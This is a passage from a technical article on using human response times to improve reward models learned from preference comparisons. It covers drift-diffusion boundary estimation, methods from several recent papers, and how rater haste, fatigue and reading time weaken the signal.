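The method computes this ratio for each pair that a person has judged repeatedly, then fits a linear regression to estimate how much each feature of the options is worth. It helps most when preferences are strong. With a boundary of 1, people choose the better option 98.2% of the time when v is 2 and 99.97% when v is 4, so distinguishing the two from choices alone would take a great many choices. The average decision time, however, falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. When preferences are weak, decision times add little information but don't make the estimates worse.

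The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of human choices, then simulated new choices and response times from the fitted models. Using the response times reduced errors in finding the best option in all three datasets. The researchers acknowledge that response times may be unreliable when crowd workers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out the unreliable ones.

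Most preference datasets contain each comparison only once, so there is no average time to divide by. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, get around this by training a second model to predict the average time for each pair. An error in that prediction would normally pass straight into the scores, so they use a loss that largely cancels it:

(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

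Y is the choice, T the recorded time, t the predicted average time, r₀ a rough first estimate of the score gap from choices alone, and r the gap that training adjusts. Take a pair with a true gap of 0.5 and a boundary of 1, where the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.92. If the second model wrongly predicts an average time of 1.2, dividing the average choice by that prediction gives a gap of 0.39, which is 23% too low. The loss above, with a first estimate of 0.4 that is 20% too low, gives 0.48. That is only about 5% too low because the two errors multiply.

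In one set of simulations, Sawarni and colleagues raised the boundary from 0.5 to 2.5. The average squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 when they used choices alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 with their method. Every simulated person within a run had the same boundary. Their largest experiment used real prompts and images from a public dataset, but they simulated the choices and times there too.

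Echenique and colleagues address a different problem, disagreement among raters. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer B (v = −0.5) and 30% strongly prefer A (v = 2). The average difference in value is 0.25 in favour of A, but with a boundary of 1, raters choose A in only 48% of comparisons. A reward model trained on choices alone would therefore rank B higher. Their method weights each choice according to how long it took, so that the weighted choices average out to the true mean of v, even if each rater contributes only one label.

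The weights depend on the boundary, which the method estimates from the fastest responses, because noisy evidence rarely reaches a distant boundary quickly. For a large number k,

b ≈ −ln(average of e^(−k × time)) / √(2k)

A refined version compares the result at two values of k to remove most of the remaining error.

They tested the method on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller payment today and $10 later. The method scored about 0.998 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the group's average preferences, while using choices alone scored 0.993 to 0.994. This is a small gain on a task with two simple features. The group average was also calculated from Bradley–Terry models fitted to each person's choices, so any differences in their boundaries carry over into it.

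Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a model that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer version will infer some people's preferences incorrectly even with unlimited data on their choices, and that adding response times removes this error. The proof assumes that everyone has the same boundary.

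| Method | Source of the response times | Assumption about the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* | Simulated from models fitted to real people | Constant for each person |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Simulated | The same for everyone |
| Echenique and colleagues | Simulated, and real times from choices about money | The same for everyone, but unknown |
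| Sun and colleagues | Simulated and real decision data | Fixed at one half for everyone |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Simulated, and real times from preference raters | None stated, but faster choices must be stronger within each group |

### When fatigue or a deadline moves the boundary

A rater under time pressure lowers her boundary, but most of these methods assume that she doesn't. For the moderate pair in the earlier example, with v = 0.5, lowering the boundary from 2 to 1 raises the ratio of average choice to average time from 0.25 to 0.5. A developer who used this ratio would conclude that the rater's preference was twice as strong when she was hurried. A developer who used only her choices would conclude that it was half as strong, because the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.

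Mixed boundaries are especially damaging to the method of Echenique and colleagues. They prove that its estimate of the boundary then approaches the lowest one in the data, however few people have it. If 10% of labels come from hurried raters with a boundary of 1 and the rest from careful raters with a boundary of 2, the estimate will settle near 1 once there are enough labels. Using that value for the careful raters shrinks a true difference of 0.5 to about 0.06, because the formula gives almost no weight to choices as slow as theirs. Careless clicks after a second or two could push the estimate even lower.

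Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each group that the developer can observe, such as each type of task. For fatigue and haste, the groups would be time limits and stages of the shift. This can work because choices and times respond to the boundary in opposite ways:

b² = log-odds of the choices / (2 × ratio of average choice to average time)

For the careful rater this gives 2 / (2 × 0.25) = 4, so b is 2. For the hurried one it gives 1 / (2 × 0.5) = 1, so b is 1. Both then have a v of 0.5. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* tested an existing estimator that combines choices and times in this way and found it less dependable than the simple ratio. But the simulated people in that test never changed their boundaries, so it could not show the combined estimator's main advantage.

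Under a hard deadline, raters who are still undecided all choose when time runs out, so a near tie and a moderate difference can have the same recorded time. Lapses also make response time a misleading measure of preference strength. A rater who guesses after five seconds appears to have a very strong preference, and one who drifts off for a minute before making an easy choice appears to have a weak one.

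Reading time is the largest obstacle for text. The basic boundary estimate of Echenique and colleagues grows without limit if every recorded time includes a fixed delay. Their corrected version assumes a constant delay, but reading time varies with the length of the responses and how much the rater skips. Sawarni and colleagues show that small errors in the assumed delay do little harm to their method, but this result does not cover an error of several minutes around a one-minute decision.

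### Ranking times within a session

Kaufmann and colleagues' method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of the response times, so it does not need to estimate the boundary. It groups comparisons that should be alike, such as those from the same rater or session, and sorts each group from fastest to slowest. Training then favours score gaps that follow the same order, with the largest gap for the fastest choice.

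Suppose a group contains one quick choice and one slow one. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1.7 above the rejected one in the quick comparison and 0.5 above it in the slow one, the formula assigns the observed order a probability of 42%. If the two leads are swapped, the probability is 17%, so training moves the scores towards giving the quick choice the larger lead. For a group with a single comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

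Grouping by rater helps because people differ in speed for reasons unrelated to preference. If someone takes twice as long over everything, their times still fall in the same order. In simulations where each group had its own speed, ResponseRank matched the standard model with 61–83% of the data. When the researchers ranked all the times together, accuracy fell below that of the standard model. In the drift-diffusion simulation, accuracy was 77.7% with grouping, 69.9% without it, and 76.3% for the standard model, so even with grouping the gain was modest. The simulated groups differed in speed but shared one boundary, so these results don't show how well the method works when raters hurry.

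If a rater's boundary is lower for a whole session, ranking within that session still works, because it doesn't compare her hurried choices with her careful ones. It fails when the boundary falls during the session. If the boundary drops from 2 to 1 between the first hour and the fourth, a clear difference (v = 1.5) takes 1.33 units of time on average in the first hour and a near tie (v = 0.1) takes 1.00 in the fourth, so the near tie would usually rank as the stronger preference. Ranking within half-hour blocks would limit the damage, but smaller groups more often contain only one comparison, which leaves nothing to rank its time against. When Kaufmann and colleagues grouped comparisons by rater alone, 2% were the only one in their group. Grouping by 32 categories of text length as well raised that to 42%.

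They also ran what seems to be the only test of these methods on real response times from people comparing language model outputs. They used MultiPref, a dataset with four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons, which records how long its 227 annotators took. Ranking by those times produced a reward model that scored 47.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 47.7% for random ranking and 52.6% for the standard model. Ranking by how strongly the four annotators agreed raised the score to 55.6%, so the ranking method works when its signal is good.

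In this dataset, the times were a poor signal of preference strength. Within each annotator's labels, time had a correlation of 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement, which weakened to −0.05 after accounting for length. The recorded times also included rating several qualities and justifying the choices, which Kaufmann and colleagues think obscured the link between time and preference strength. They also suggest that some fast annotators may have done poor work, and the method would have treated their labels as strong preferences.

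A simpler task with a separate record of decision time might give better results. For data like MultiPref, using time as evidence of lapses is safer. In the corrected Bradley–Terry model, the developer could let λ rise when a rater chose faster than anyone could have read both responses, and use the gold items to estimate by how much.
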